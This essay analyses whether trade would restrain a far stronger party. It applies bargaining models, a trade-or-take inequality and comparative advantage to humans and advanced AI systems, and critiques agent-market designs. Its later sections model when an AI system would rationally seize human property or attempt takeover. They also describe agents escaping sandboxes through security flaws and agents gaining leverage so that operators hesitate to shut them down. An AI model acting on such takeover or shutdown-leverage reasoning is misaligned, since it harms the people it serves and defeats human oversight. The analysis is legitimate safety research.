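# Does trade restrain the strong? Models of cooperation under large technological asymmetry

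## The argument that trade keeps the strong peaceful

Economists have long distinguished making and exchanging goods from taking what others have made. Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action in 1881 into contract, to which everyone affected consents, and war, to which they do not. Vilfredo Pareto drew the distinction between making and taking in 1906. Taking then largely dropped out of economic theory. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, a collection that opens with his 1993 presidential address to the Western Economic Association, complained that the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* had no entry for crime, war or politics. Most models of exchange still assume that someone enforces property rights perfectly and at no cost. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, contrast that assumption with the more than two trillion dollars that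 governments worldwide spent on their militaries in 2023, about 2.3 percent of world output.

Textbook models of markets assume free and perfect enforcement. Without it, a party that would win a fight could take what a weaker party has instead of paying for it. The usual argument that it would still choose to trade is that fighting uses up resources and destroys part of the prize, while a trading partner left in peace keeps producing things worth buying. Supporters of China's entry into the World Trade Organization made a version of this argument. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies it to humans and future AI systems, and proposes giving such systems the right to own property and make contracts so that both sides have more to gain from peace.

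The evidence on states and communities tends to support the argument but does not settle it. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 literature review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. Skaperdas and Vaidya, however, cite Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who found that multilateral trade tends to make peace less likely.

### Gains from trade and the disagreement point

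Gains from trade are how much better off two parties are in total when they trade than when they leave each other alone. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a buyer and a seller each have a utility of 1 if they don't trade. If the buyer values the good at 6 and pays 3 for it, each ends up with a utility of 3. Their combined utility rises from 2 to 6, so the gains from trade are 4.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For the buyer and seller it is 1 each, because the seller keeps the good and the buyer keeps the money. If the parties can attack each other, failing to agree may lead to a fight, and the disagreement point is then what each would expect to get from fighting. In a model of this kind by Skaperdas and Vaidya, two parties arm and then either divide a contested income or fight over it, and fighting destroys part of the income.

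An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a bargain. Suppose the contested income is 100, a fight would destroy 40 of it, and the stronger party has a 90 percent chance of winning. Leaving aside the cost of arms, which both sides have already paid, the stronger party can expect 54 of the remaining 60 from fighting and the weaker party 6. Neither will accept less in a settlement. If they share equally the 40 that peace saves, the stronger party gets 74 and the weaker party 26. With even odds of winning, each would get 50. This difference does not depend on how productive either party is. Peace can therefore hold on terms that are very bad for the weaker party, so showing that trade prevents war does not show that trade will be fair.

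### Two games

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only its own choice, and it need not be good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if neither does. Salib and Goldstein use this game to describe humans and AI systems with conflicting goals and no legal relations between them. The payoffs below are schematic, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

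| | Other side attacks | Other side stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Stay peaceful** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful if its neighbour attacks. It gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful if its neighbour is peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Buyers and sellers with no courts to enforce their bargains face the same problem on a small scale, since each does best by withholding what they promised.

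In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3, and a failed solo stag hunt nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, since neither hunter gains by switching alone. A hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other will too is more than three in four. Cooperation therefore depends on each hunter's confidence in the other, unlike in a single prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better even if the other player is certain to cooperate.

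The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in the reward for attacking a peaceful neighbour. If that reward falls from 5,000 to 2,500 in the table, mutual peace becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual attack. Each side then prefers peace if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a stag hunt might better describe conflict between humans and AI systems. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is harder to solve.

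In their table, both sides have identical payoffs, so neither is stronger, and some of the danger comes from fear of being attacked first. A party with an overwhelming lead has little to fear, so it can simply compare what it would gain by taking by force with what it gains from peace.

### Productive and coercive advantage

A productive advantage lets a party make more from the same inputs, while a coercive advantage lets it seize, destroy or compel with little loss to itself. Either can exist without the other, although advanced societies have often had both, which makes it easy to treat them as a single quantity called power. Skaperdas and Vaidya observe that knights and lords seem to have consumed more than the peasants who produced the goods.

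Skaperdas and Vaidya also give a model in which higher productivity weakens a party's position. Two parties start with equal resources. One can turn its resources into fish and the other into corn, and either can turn them into guns, which determine how the combined product is divided. The party whose output is worth more at the margin gives up more with each gun it makes, so it arms less and gets the smaller share. If property were secure, it would have earned the larger income. Skaperdas and Vaidya call this a tendency and accept that the party that receives more may also be the better producer. They cite a model by Gonzalez in which parties turn down a superior technology, offered free, because adopting it would put them at a disadvantage in the struggle over output. Their example of a neglected invention is the water mill, which was known in the Roman world by the first century but not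 generally adopted until the eleventh, although a delay that long could have many causes.

That model takes a gun to be equally effective in either party's hands. To represent a lead in weapons, economists adjust the contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning. In a simple version, party A's chance is

p = ψa / (ψa + (1 − ψ)b),

where a and b are the two sides' efforts and ψ, a number between 0 and 1, measures A's edge from military technology or favourable geography. At ψ = 0.5 equal efforts give equal chances. At ψ = 0.9 equal efforts give A a 90 percent chance, and B would have to spend nine times as much as A to reach even odds.

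Productive advantage and coercive advantage affect different parts of the stronger party's decision. Ricardo's theorem, which shows that a party that is better at making everything can still gain from trade, concerns only productive advantage. Coercive advantage determines what the stronger party could have without trade.

### Five premises

The argument that trade keeps the strong peaceful depends on five premises:

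1. The weaker party has something the stronger party would pay for.
2. Buying it beats taking it.
3. Future trade counts enough in the stronger party's present decision.
4. Promises stay credible as the balance of power shifts.
5. Some enforcer, or a balance of power, protects property.

Salib and Goldstein concede that humans would lose this protection if they had nothing to offer AI systems, because seizure would again be the systems' best strategy. They add that humans could sell their resources only once, and that afterwards only the continuing value of human labour would give AI systems a reason for restraint.

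Whether a stronger party gains more by buying than by taking depends considerably on what it wants. An invader can hold a mine or a warehouse, but skilled work and local knowledge are harder to seize because the people who provide them can withhold effort or leave.

The usual measure of how much a party values the future is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 equal to the value now of a payoff of 1 received one round later. If a party gains 10 every round forever and its discount factor is d, the whole stream is worth 10/(1 − d), counting the current round. That is 100 at d = 0.9 but only 20 at d = 0.5, where a fairly small prize today would outweigh it.

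Even sincere parties can have difficulty making credible promises. A side that expects to be overtaken may attack while it still can, because it doubts that the other side will keep to today's terms once power has shifted. Trade may cause that shift by enriching a potential enemy. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin in which the smaller of two countries gains relatively more from trade and also arms more heavily than one would otherwise expect. If the larger country is large enough, it responds by cutting off trade. Skaperdas and Vaidya think the model helps explain American sanctions against Japan before the Second World War. In that case the prospect of conflict ended trade, whereas the argument predicts that trade prevents conflict.

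A court can make a buyer pay for a delivery, but it can do little about a broken promise not to conquer because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, the victor would have removed both the court and the plaintiff. Protection against conquest has to come from a third party that the attacker cannot defeat, or from the victim's own ability to damage the attacker.

The premise that property is protected differs in kind from the other four. Where a good police force protects property, a person with nothing to sell is still fairly safe from robbery, and the other premises hardly matter to that person's safety. In that case the police keep the peace, which allows trade among other things. The claim that trade itself restrains the strong therefore has to be tested where enforcement is weak or absent.

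### The trade-or-take comparison

For that situation the stronger party's choice comes down to one inequality. It prefers trade when

T > pV − F.

T is the present value of the stronger party's gains from continued trade. V is the value to it of the weaker party's holdings, p is its chance of seizing them, and F is the cost of fighting, including destruction and the risk of losing what it already has. The comparison assumes that seizure ends trade, and it leaves out intermediate options such as tribute.

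Suppose the stronger party values each party's holdings, including its own, at 100 and gains 4 a year from trade. With a discount factor of 0.9, T is 40. Suppose also that the loser of a war loses everything. In the first two columns below, fielding an army costs 10 and a victory destroys a fifth of the prize. In the third, better weapons have cut the cost of the army to 2 and the destruction to a twentieth. The figures are invented, and rounded where necessary.

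| | Near-equal parties | Clear lead | Overwhelming lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Expected prize, pV | 55 | 80 | 99 |
| Cost of the army | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Expected destruction | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Expected loss of own holdings | 45 | 20 | 1 |
| Expected gain from taking, pV − F | −11 | 34 | 91 |
| Value of trade, T | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Better choice | Trade | Trade | Take |

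Between near-equals, attacking loses 11 even without trade. Trade adds to the benefits of peace, but the danger of defeat is enough to deter an attack. The argument fits best when one party has a clear lead, because attacking would gain 34 without trade but would forfeit trade worth 40. Under an overwhelming lead, attacking gains 91 before subtracting the lost trade. Trade would prevent the attack only if the stronger party gained more than 9 a year from it instead of 4, or had a discount factor above about 0.956.

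If the army and the destruction cost what they do in the first two columns, the expected gain from taking is 180p − 110. It turns positive when the chance of success passes about 61 percent, and it overtakes the value of trade at about 83 percent. Trade decides the outcome only between those two points. Different costs would move them, but the pattern helps to explain why people who see peace between roughly equal trading partners can overestimate how much trade contributed to it. The inequality also omits the advantage of striking first. If that advantage is large, one of two near-equals may attack even though it prefers trade, because it fears that the other will.

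A technological lead can change all four terms. Better weapons raise p. They may also lower F by sparing the attacker's forces and leaving more of the prize intact. Skaperdas and Vaidya illustrate the importance of destruction with an example of two unarmed parties who, by custom, split a contested income in half. Either could arm very slightly, attack, and be certain to win, since the other has no arms. If fighting destroys more than half of the income, the winner ends up with less than its customary share, so neither has a reason to attack. The custom breaks down when fighting destroys less than that. Cheaper and more precise force can therefore undo a peaceful arrangement between parties who have no quarrel.

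Productive technology affects both V and T, and the direction of its overall effect is less certain. A party that can make more out of land, ore or computing hardware has more to gain from owning them, which raises V. The same skill may raise T by giving the party better goods to sell and more reasons to buy, or lower T by letting it make what it used to import. Salib and Goldstein accordingly limit their argument to AI systems of "moderate power", roughly human-level give or take a wide margin, for which all-out conflict is a real gamble. They think comparative advantage could keep some far more capable systems interested in trade. But they allow that a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. T and F would then both be close to zero, and the system would do better to take any holdings it valued than to trade for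 them.

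## Cooperative AI and agent markets: what their models leave out

Most designs for markets of software agents leave out the option of taking property by force. Participants can bargain, buy, cheat or refuse to deal, so the stronger party never has to choose between trading and taking. This is often a reasonable simplification, since programs that share a well-run computer cannot rob one another. It becomes a problem when people use such models to predict how agents would behave if they controlled robots, weapons or data centres.

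In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed agoric computing, named after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace. *Markets and Computation* describes programs, called objects, that own processor time and memory, sell services to one another and earn royalties for their programmers. Miller later applied similar ideas to society as a whole in a book with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann 2024), an updated version of that book, recommends voluntary cooperation as a rule for people, institutions and AI systems with different goals.

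Markets are only one part of cooperative AI research. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's agenda, which is to study how machines, people and institutions can improve their joint welfare by understanding one another, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies market design to AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for their users.

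| | Players | What they exchange | Who enforces the rules | Seizing or destroying property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Markets and Computation* | Software objects, their owners and users | Processor time, memory, services | The programming language or operating system; trusted third parties for some contracts | Impossible between objects; a hardware problem otherwise |
| Dafoe and colleagues | AI systems, people, institutions | Any joint benefit | Commitments and institutions | Coercion is a recognised danger |
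| Duettmann | People, institutions, AI systems | Whatever they agree on | Contracts, some of them in code, and decentralised defence | A threat to defend against |
| Tomašev and colleagues | AI agents acting for users and groups; people and businesses | Computing power, data, priority, physical tasks | Code, AI overseers, human reviewers, regulators | Fraud and hacking, but not physical force |

### Making theft impossible

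In an agoric system, one object cannot read or alter the contents of another. It can send messages to another object only if it created that object or was given access by its own creator or by another object that had access. The programming language or the operating system enforces these restrictions. *Markets and Computation* contrasts this with human law, which can only penalise people who break it. *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler's companion paper, says that software entities under such rules "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light".

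The companion paper compares the strategies that would survive in such a market with those that survive in nature. Animals get food by overpowering other organisms, so predators evolve better teeth, prey evolve better armour, and both devote much of their resources to the arms race. In an idealised market, nobody can seize anything. Nobody can live off gifts for long either, because entities that give their goods away will be outcompeted by those that don't. To get goods from others, an entity must therefore offer something in return. Since fraud is still possible, Miller and Drexler expect the survivors to be productive as sellers and wary as buyers.

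Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion depends mostly on the first. Trade prevails in this market because the rules already exclude its main competitor, seizure. If seizure were possible, an entity could also do well as a predator, and the argument would no longer single out trade. *Comparative Ecology* acknowledges that physical law is the only fundamental constraint on real human markets, and it credits institutions such as laws, courts and banks with moving humans from predation towards trade.

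The same paper also draws on two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs. In each game, two programs played about 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in the same proportions as in Salib and Goldstein's table. TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both tournaments. The tournament rules gave every program the same power to punish, and no program could eliminate its opponent during a game. A program that had been cheated therefore always got another move, whereas the loser of a war may not.

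Secure property doesn't guarantee an agoric object's survival, either. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller 1988) proposes auctions for processor time and market-negotiated rents for the memory that objects occupy. An object that nobody wants has no income to pay rent, so the system eventually evicts it and reuses the memory. That is fine for an obsolete lookup table, and Miller and Drexler say there is no moral case for protecting the freedom of simple programs. But an agent with interests of its own would also die if it had nothing to sell, even in a market without violence.

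### The hardware underneath

Miller and Drexler also explain why software cannot provide this protection by itself. Security depends on what a program is unable to do, and adding a layer of software doesn't remove any abilities that exist below it. Suppose a secure market runs inside an interpreter, a program that executes other programs, on an insecure computer. The interpreter protects the objects in the market from one another, but programs that run directly on the computer can bypass it and do anything to those objects.

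This reasoning extends to the physical machine. Someone who controls the machine can cut its power or carry it away, no matter what its software forbids. *Markets and Computation* raises this point in discussing how to prevent software copying, and concludes that real protection needs hardware that blocks physical attacks. One option is to keep the machines in a vault and sell access over a network. Another is an "opaque box" containing a processor, a battery, sensors that detect attempts to open it, and memory that holds the key needed to decrypt the software. If someone tampers with the box, it erases the key and any other sensitive data.

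An opaque box protects the software by lowering V, the value of what the attacker would get in the trade-or-take comparison, because the attacker ends up with hardware but no usable software. Miller and Drexler suggest that spreading a program across many machines would help too, since stealing it would then be more like stealing a railway than a car. That lowers p, the chance of success, and raises F, the cost of the attempt. Neither measure does much against an attacker who wants the building or its electricity supply, or who wants a competitor gone.

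### Buying computing time through escrow

Suppose agent A wants to buy computing time from agent B, which owns ten servers. The result is worth 800 tokens to A, and the work costs B 300. They agree on a price of 500, so A would gain 300 and B would gain 200. Neither trusts the other, so they use an escrow program, which holds A's payment and releases it when B delivers. The program works as follows:

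1. A deposits 500 tokens and B deposits a bond of 200.
2. B runs the job and submits the result.
3. The program checks the result. If it is correct, B receives the payment and gets its bond back.
4. If no correct result arrives by the deadline, A gets its 500 back and also receives B's bond.

The program solves the problem it was written for. A cannot refuse to pay after delivery, because it no longer controls the tokens. B gains 200 by delivering and loses 200 by failing to, so it delivers. The result has to be easy for a machine to check. Otherwise, both sides need to trust someone to judge the performance, as *Markets and Computation* says of bonds generally.

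Suppose A can also send robots to B's building to carry off the servers, which are worth 20,000 tokens to A. The raid would cost A 2,000 tokens. All figures here are invented.

| What A does | What the escrow program does | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the computing time | Pays B | 300 |
| Takes the servers, and nobody reports it | Refunds A and gives it B's bond | 18,200 |
| Takes the servers, and a trusted witness reports it | Withholds A's 500 | 17,500 |
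| Takes servers that lock themselves, and nobody reports it | Refunds A and gives it B's bond | −300 |

In the second row, the escrow program pays the thief. B cannot deliver without its servers, and the program's only information is that the deadline passed without a result, so it treats B as at fault.

A witness, such as a camera or an inspector that both parties trust, would correct the mistake but would hardly change A's decision. The program could then withhold A's 500 tokens, but it can only penalise A with tokens that A has already deposited. A larger bond from A would help if it exceeded 17,200 tokens, but that is more than 34 times the price of the computing time, and few buyers would tie up that much money for such a small purchase. Losing tokens would also matter less to A if it could take computing power and energy directly, because the currency's purpose is to pay for them.

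The lock in the last row works better than the opaque box because the servers stop working when someone moves them. If that cuts their value to A from 20,000 to 1,500 as scrap, the raid costs more than it brings in. Code can therefore contribute to physical security when the stolen goods need code to function. The lock doesn't help with land, metals or fuel. It also fails if A can remove it, which an agent with a large technological lead may well be able to do.

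In 1988, before blockchains existed, Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way to transfer money between mutually untrusted machines without a trusted bank. A blockchain, which is a shared ledger kept by many computers, reduces the need for that bank, and programs known as smart contracts can run an escrow on it automatically. These technologies improve the enforcement of payment, but they would not change any of the figures for the raid.

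### Unequal agents and the threat of expulsion

Tomašev and colleagues discuss inequality between agents at some length, but mainly as inequality in bargaining. They cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They worry that people with more money will buy better agents, which will then earn them more money.

Tomašev and colleagues consider one remedy from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. The outcome passes Dworkin's envy test if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may still bid more skilfully or get more out of what it wins. Equal budgets also don't remove coercive advantages, such as one agent's ability to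 switch another off.

In their robotics example, robot A offers to pay robot B, which is close to where a task needs doing, for the time and energy the task would take. B may pay a third agent for information about whether the price is fair, and then accepts or refuses. A cannot push B aside or take its battery. That is probably realistic for two delivery companies in the same city, because a company whose robots attacked a competitor's would end up in court. It's less clear what would keep A from using force if nobody could hold its owner to account, or if it had no owner.

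*Virtual Agent Economies* does address some kinds of taking. It describes "agent traps", which are websites or messages designed to trick agents into giving up money or private information. It also covers hacking by other agents, and attackers who create many fake identities to claim more than their share of a common resource. The paper proposes to counter these dangers with tamper-proof records, digital credentials and proof that a real person stands behind an account. AI overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity. Automated adjudicators could then freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts would review the hardest cases.

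The strongest penalty the market itself can impose is expulsion. Regulators could revoke an agent's credentials and make it illegal for others to deal with it. The agent's loss depends on what it can get elsewhere. If the market is worth 40 to an agent and the next best option is worth 10, it loses 30 by being expelled. If it could make a net gain of 60 by taking goods from people outside the market, it might leave without waiting to be expelled. In most market models, leaving is harmless because an agent that leaves simply stops trading, but an agent with a coercive advantage can still affect everyone in the market after it leaves.

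Simulations could help show when that starts to matter. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes "economic world models", in which policymakers could test a tax reform or a new regulation on simulated households, firms and banks. In its financial examples, investors and banks act under leverage limits, collateral constraints and margin requirements. A modeller could add the option of seizing another agent's assets and vary the odds of success to see when the other agents stop investing. The results would depend heavily on the assumed cost of fighting, which is hard to estimate for weapons that don't exist yet.

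### Work that does plan for force

Other researchers have focused more on conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warned that abilities that help agents cooperate, such as understanding others and making credible commitments, could also help them coerce others. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and their discussion of conflict includes military uses and extortion. But their report is a survey of risks and doesn't calculate when a stronger agent would prefer trade to attack.

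*Gaming the Future* also proposes a defence. Duettmann expects cheaper automated weapons and surveillance to make violence easier, but is wary of giving any one government unchecked power to prevent it. She favours a decentralised system in which many parties monitor and check one another. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the book's original edition, calls this approach "multipolar active shields".

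The final chapter of the updated version, *Iterate the Game*, says that proposing a physical enforcement mechanism departs from the rest of the book's argument. The book starts by describing how voluntary cooperation emerged unplanned from a violent past, and the mechanism is meant to preserve that cooperation. The chapter's original edition, from the Foresight Institute, lists the mechanism alongside an architecture for digital commerce and a system of property rights. Both editions therefore accept that exchange sometimes needs outside protection.

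A defence with many participants works best if no participant is much stronger than the rest combined. The updated chapter recognises that AI could instead produce a single winner, and that even the prospect of one could tempt others to strike first. For stability, it says, future players must expect to do better under the existing arrangements than by trying to overthrow them. This resembles the trade-or-take comparison, with a set of institutions in place of a single trading partner.

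An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose a powerful AI system gets 100 from the existing arrangements, while a successful takeover would give it 1,000 and a failed one nothing. It should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If the others raise its share to 300, the threshold rises to 30 percent. If it is 95 percent sure of winning, they would have to offer it at least 950 of the 1,000 to deter it. *Iterate the Game* aims to make future players immensely better off than they would be without the system, but with one overwhelmingly strong player, a generous offer could leave very little for everyone else unless cooperation creates much more value than the strong player could produce alone. The shields reduce the chance that a takeover succeeds, so the others can offer less.

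The book's emphasis on voluntary exchange raises a further problem. Duettmann argues that people tend to consent only to changes they expect to benefit from, so voluntary interactions should generally make some people better off and no one worse off. But somebody has to decide what belongs to whom before the exchange begins. According to *Iterate the Game*, the boundary around a person's body is now non-negotiable and every right beyond that is a convention. A stronger party that never accepted the convention that a mine or a data centre belongs to its current owner may not regard taking it as a violation. The principle of voluntary exchange cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as voluntary.

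### How separate an agent market can be

Completely separating the agents and their market from the rest of the world is not a practical way to avoid these problems, because the agents have to deal with the outside world to be useful. An agent cannot book a hotel room for someone, for example, without dealing with the hotel. Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked agent markets a "sandbox economy", and its permeability is how far events inside and outside can affect each other. They accept that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

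They also expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to develop unless people deliberately intervene. Its permeability depends on the choices of everyone who connects an agent to something, so no single company or government controls it. A firm that keeps its agents isolated may lose business to one that doesn't, which gives each firm a reason to open its system a little further.

Their proposals for reducing permeability deal largely with money. Agents could use a separate currency, for instance, to stop a crash in their market from spreading. Automated trading is thought to have caused a similar problem in 2010, the "flash crash" in American share prices. But agents might still be able to exchange the currency for computing power or for a budget to act in the real world. Nor would a separate currency stop an agent from getting out through a security flaw. In August 2026 METR, an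 organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Once an agent escapes, the market's rules and penalties no longer constrain it, and only the defences of the systems it reaches still do.

The barrier also has to hold in the other direction. Even if a market's software is perfectly secure, somebody could raid the building that houses its machines. Its operators rely on locks, guards and police, and ultimately on a state that can protect its territory. They rarely mention these in their designs because they can take them for granted. The barrier is therefore only as reliable as this outside protection, which an agent market doesn't create and a sufficiently powerful agent might be able to defeat.

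For small trials this is probably good enough. Tomašev and colleagues suggest pilot projects such as managing a university campus's electricity grid or a city's autonomous delivery vehicles. If something goes wrong on a campus, the operators can turn the agents off and run the grid by hand for a while. That becomes much harder if similar agents manage a national grid that hospitals and factories depend on. The agents could then do great damage just by stopping work, so the operators might hesitate to shut them down. The agents would have gained a coercive advantage through ordinary trade.

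## Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping a trading partner

The argument that trade keeps the strong peaceful depends on the weaker party having something worth buying. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage (1817) appears to guarantee that it always will, even if the stronger party is better at producing everything. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that both parties exist and doesn't rule out that a worker's labour has a price but is worth less than the land and energy that keep the worker alive.

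### Ricardo's result

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues against the idea that very capable AI systems would leave humanity alone. In a simple example from the essay, two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia makes both faster.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
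| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours making 30 hot dogs and 8 hours making 30 buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20 hours making the same amounts. With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and sends 15 hot dogs to Freedonia in return for 30 buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9. Each country still ends up with 30 of each, but Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

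The savings arise because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns, so it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs even though it makes them more slowly than Freedonia. They trade at two buns per hot dog. Freedonia gives 2 buns for a hot dog instead of giving up 2.25 to make one itself, and Sylvania receives 2 buns for a hot dog after giving up only 1.5 to make it.

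The same reasoning gives a general proof. Suppose Freedonia needs x hours to make a hot dog and y hours to make a bun, while Sylvania needs X and Y hours. If x/y is greater than X/Y, the countries can choose a price of q buns per hot dog that lies between the two ratios. Freedonia can then buy a hot dog with q buns, which take it qy hours to make, less than the x hours it would need to make the hot dog itself. Sylvania can buy q buns with a hot dog, which takes it X hours to make, less than the qY hours it would need to make the buns itself. Both countries save time, regardless of how fast either is overall. They have nothing to gain only if the two ratios are equal.

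But the theorem doesn't determine how large the gains will be. Suppose Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at making both goods. The ratios stay the same, so the same trade still benefits both countries. Sylvania still saves five hours, but Freedonia's saving falls from one hour to 3.6 seconds. If Freedonia has 26 hours of labour available, that is a fall from about 4 percent of its labour to about 0.004 percent. Sylvania cannot make up the difference by selling more, because its hours of labour are limited. In the trade-or-take comparison, T remains positive but shrinks to almost nothing relative to the rest of Freedonia's economy.

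### What the theorem takes for granted

Labour is the only input in the hot-dog example. Sylvania's workers use no land, food or energy that Freedonia might want, and they exist whether or not anyone trades with them. Yudkowsky calls this an oversimplification and says the whole calculation depends on it.

The theorem also assumes that each side keeps its workers and resources and can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, illustrates this with Ricardo's example. Without trade, England needs 220 hours of work to produce one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Specialising raises their combined output. Both must benefit from trade, because a country that expected to lose by it would stay self-sufficient.

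Suppose the ruler of England conquers Portugal and tells everyone there what to make. He would still want cloth and wine made efficiently, so comparative advantage would still be a good guide to who should make which. But whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted for them, because he would kill them if they disobeyed, and so they could no longer fall back on self-sufficiency.

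Comparative advantage combines two claims, though people often treat it as one. The first, about efficiency, is that total output is higher when each party does the work at which it gives up least. This holds under slavery as well as free trade. The second is that both parties end up better off, which follows only if both were free to refuse.

### When a wage does not cover the cost of living

A worker reaches the subsistence threshold when the wage just covers the resources that keep the worker alive. The price of those resources depends on what else someone could do with them.

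Suppose an AI system can hire a person for a day's maintenance work or do the work itself, which would take n hours of a computer chip's time. Each chip-hour would earn r in its best other use, so the system will pay at most n × r for the person's labour. The land and energy that support the person for a day would earn s in their best other use. The figures below are invented.

| | Chip-hours for the job, n | Value of a chip-hour, r | Highest wage, n × r | Cost of subsistence, s | Wage minus subsistence |
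|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 2 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Software becomes ten times as efficient at the job | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Chips also become ten times as valuable | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Land and energy also become ten times as valuable | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 300 | −200 |

When only the software has improved, human labour still has a positive price. The system would pay up to 10 for a day's work, and a person with no better option would gain by accepting. Both sides are better off than if they ignored each other, as in Ricardo's theorem. But the land and energy that support the worker would earn 30 a day in other uses, so keeping the worker costs 20 a day more than the work is worth.

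The outcome then depends on who owns the land. A worker who owns the land can live on it and treat the wage as extra income. A tenant who earns 10 cannot pay a rent of 30, and could starve without anyone breaking a contract or using force. A party strong enough to evict the owner would have a reason to do so even though it gains from hiring him.

Better technology may reduce the amount of land and energy a person needs. The human body runs on only about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky points out, although farming, heating and transport use far more. But s depends on the value of these resources as well as their quantity, and their value rises if AI systems can do more with them. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes a similar point about workers in general: comparative advantage implies that some human labour will remain valuable, but implies nothing about wages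 or the number of jobs.

### The horse

The horse is the standard example of a worker whose pay fell below the cost of its keep. The example is instructive because industrial technology at first increased demand for horses. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes how railways and steamships took over long-distance transport while the economy grew so much that demand for short-distance haulage more than made up for the loss. Railway companies used horses to move wagons where there was no track. Some people had predicted that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete, and for a long time they seemed wrong.

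By about 1920, machines could do almost everything a horse could. Lorries, helped by better roads, took over haulage, and combine harvesters took over much of the farm work. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to roughly 3 million by 1970. In Britain, the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and was below 2 million by 1924.

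The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always a wage at which all working horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding their replacements. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), puts less weight on feed, which was getting cheaper, and thinks the important costs were urban land for stables and the human time that horses required. Lowenstein emphasises the farmland that grew their feed. In all three accounts, people found more profitable uses for what the horses needed. Lowenstein adds that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to set aside that much land for them permanently.

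Horses, however, never traded. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that they could not refuse to work and that their owners decided what became of them. Their decline shows that labour can become worth less than its upkeep, but it is not an example of voluntary trade failing to protect a party that relied on it.

Humans also have advantages that horses lacked. They can learn new jobs, and better tools make their work more valuable. They own land, businesses and, for now, the AI systems themselves, and they can vote for taxes and pensions. A person with a secure income from property doesn't need a wage above subsistence. These differences are a good reason not to predict human unemployment from a graph of the horse population. They are less reassuring if the stronger party can also learn the new jobs and doesn't have to respect human property.

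### Replacing the trading partner

Even a trading partner that produces more than it consumes may not be the best use of the space it occupies. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy raised this objection in a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, arguing that relying on gains from trade assumes that an AI system would have neither the will nor the opportunity to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner.

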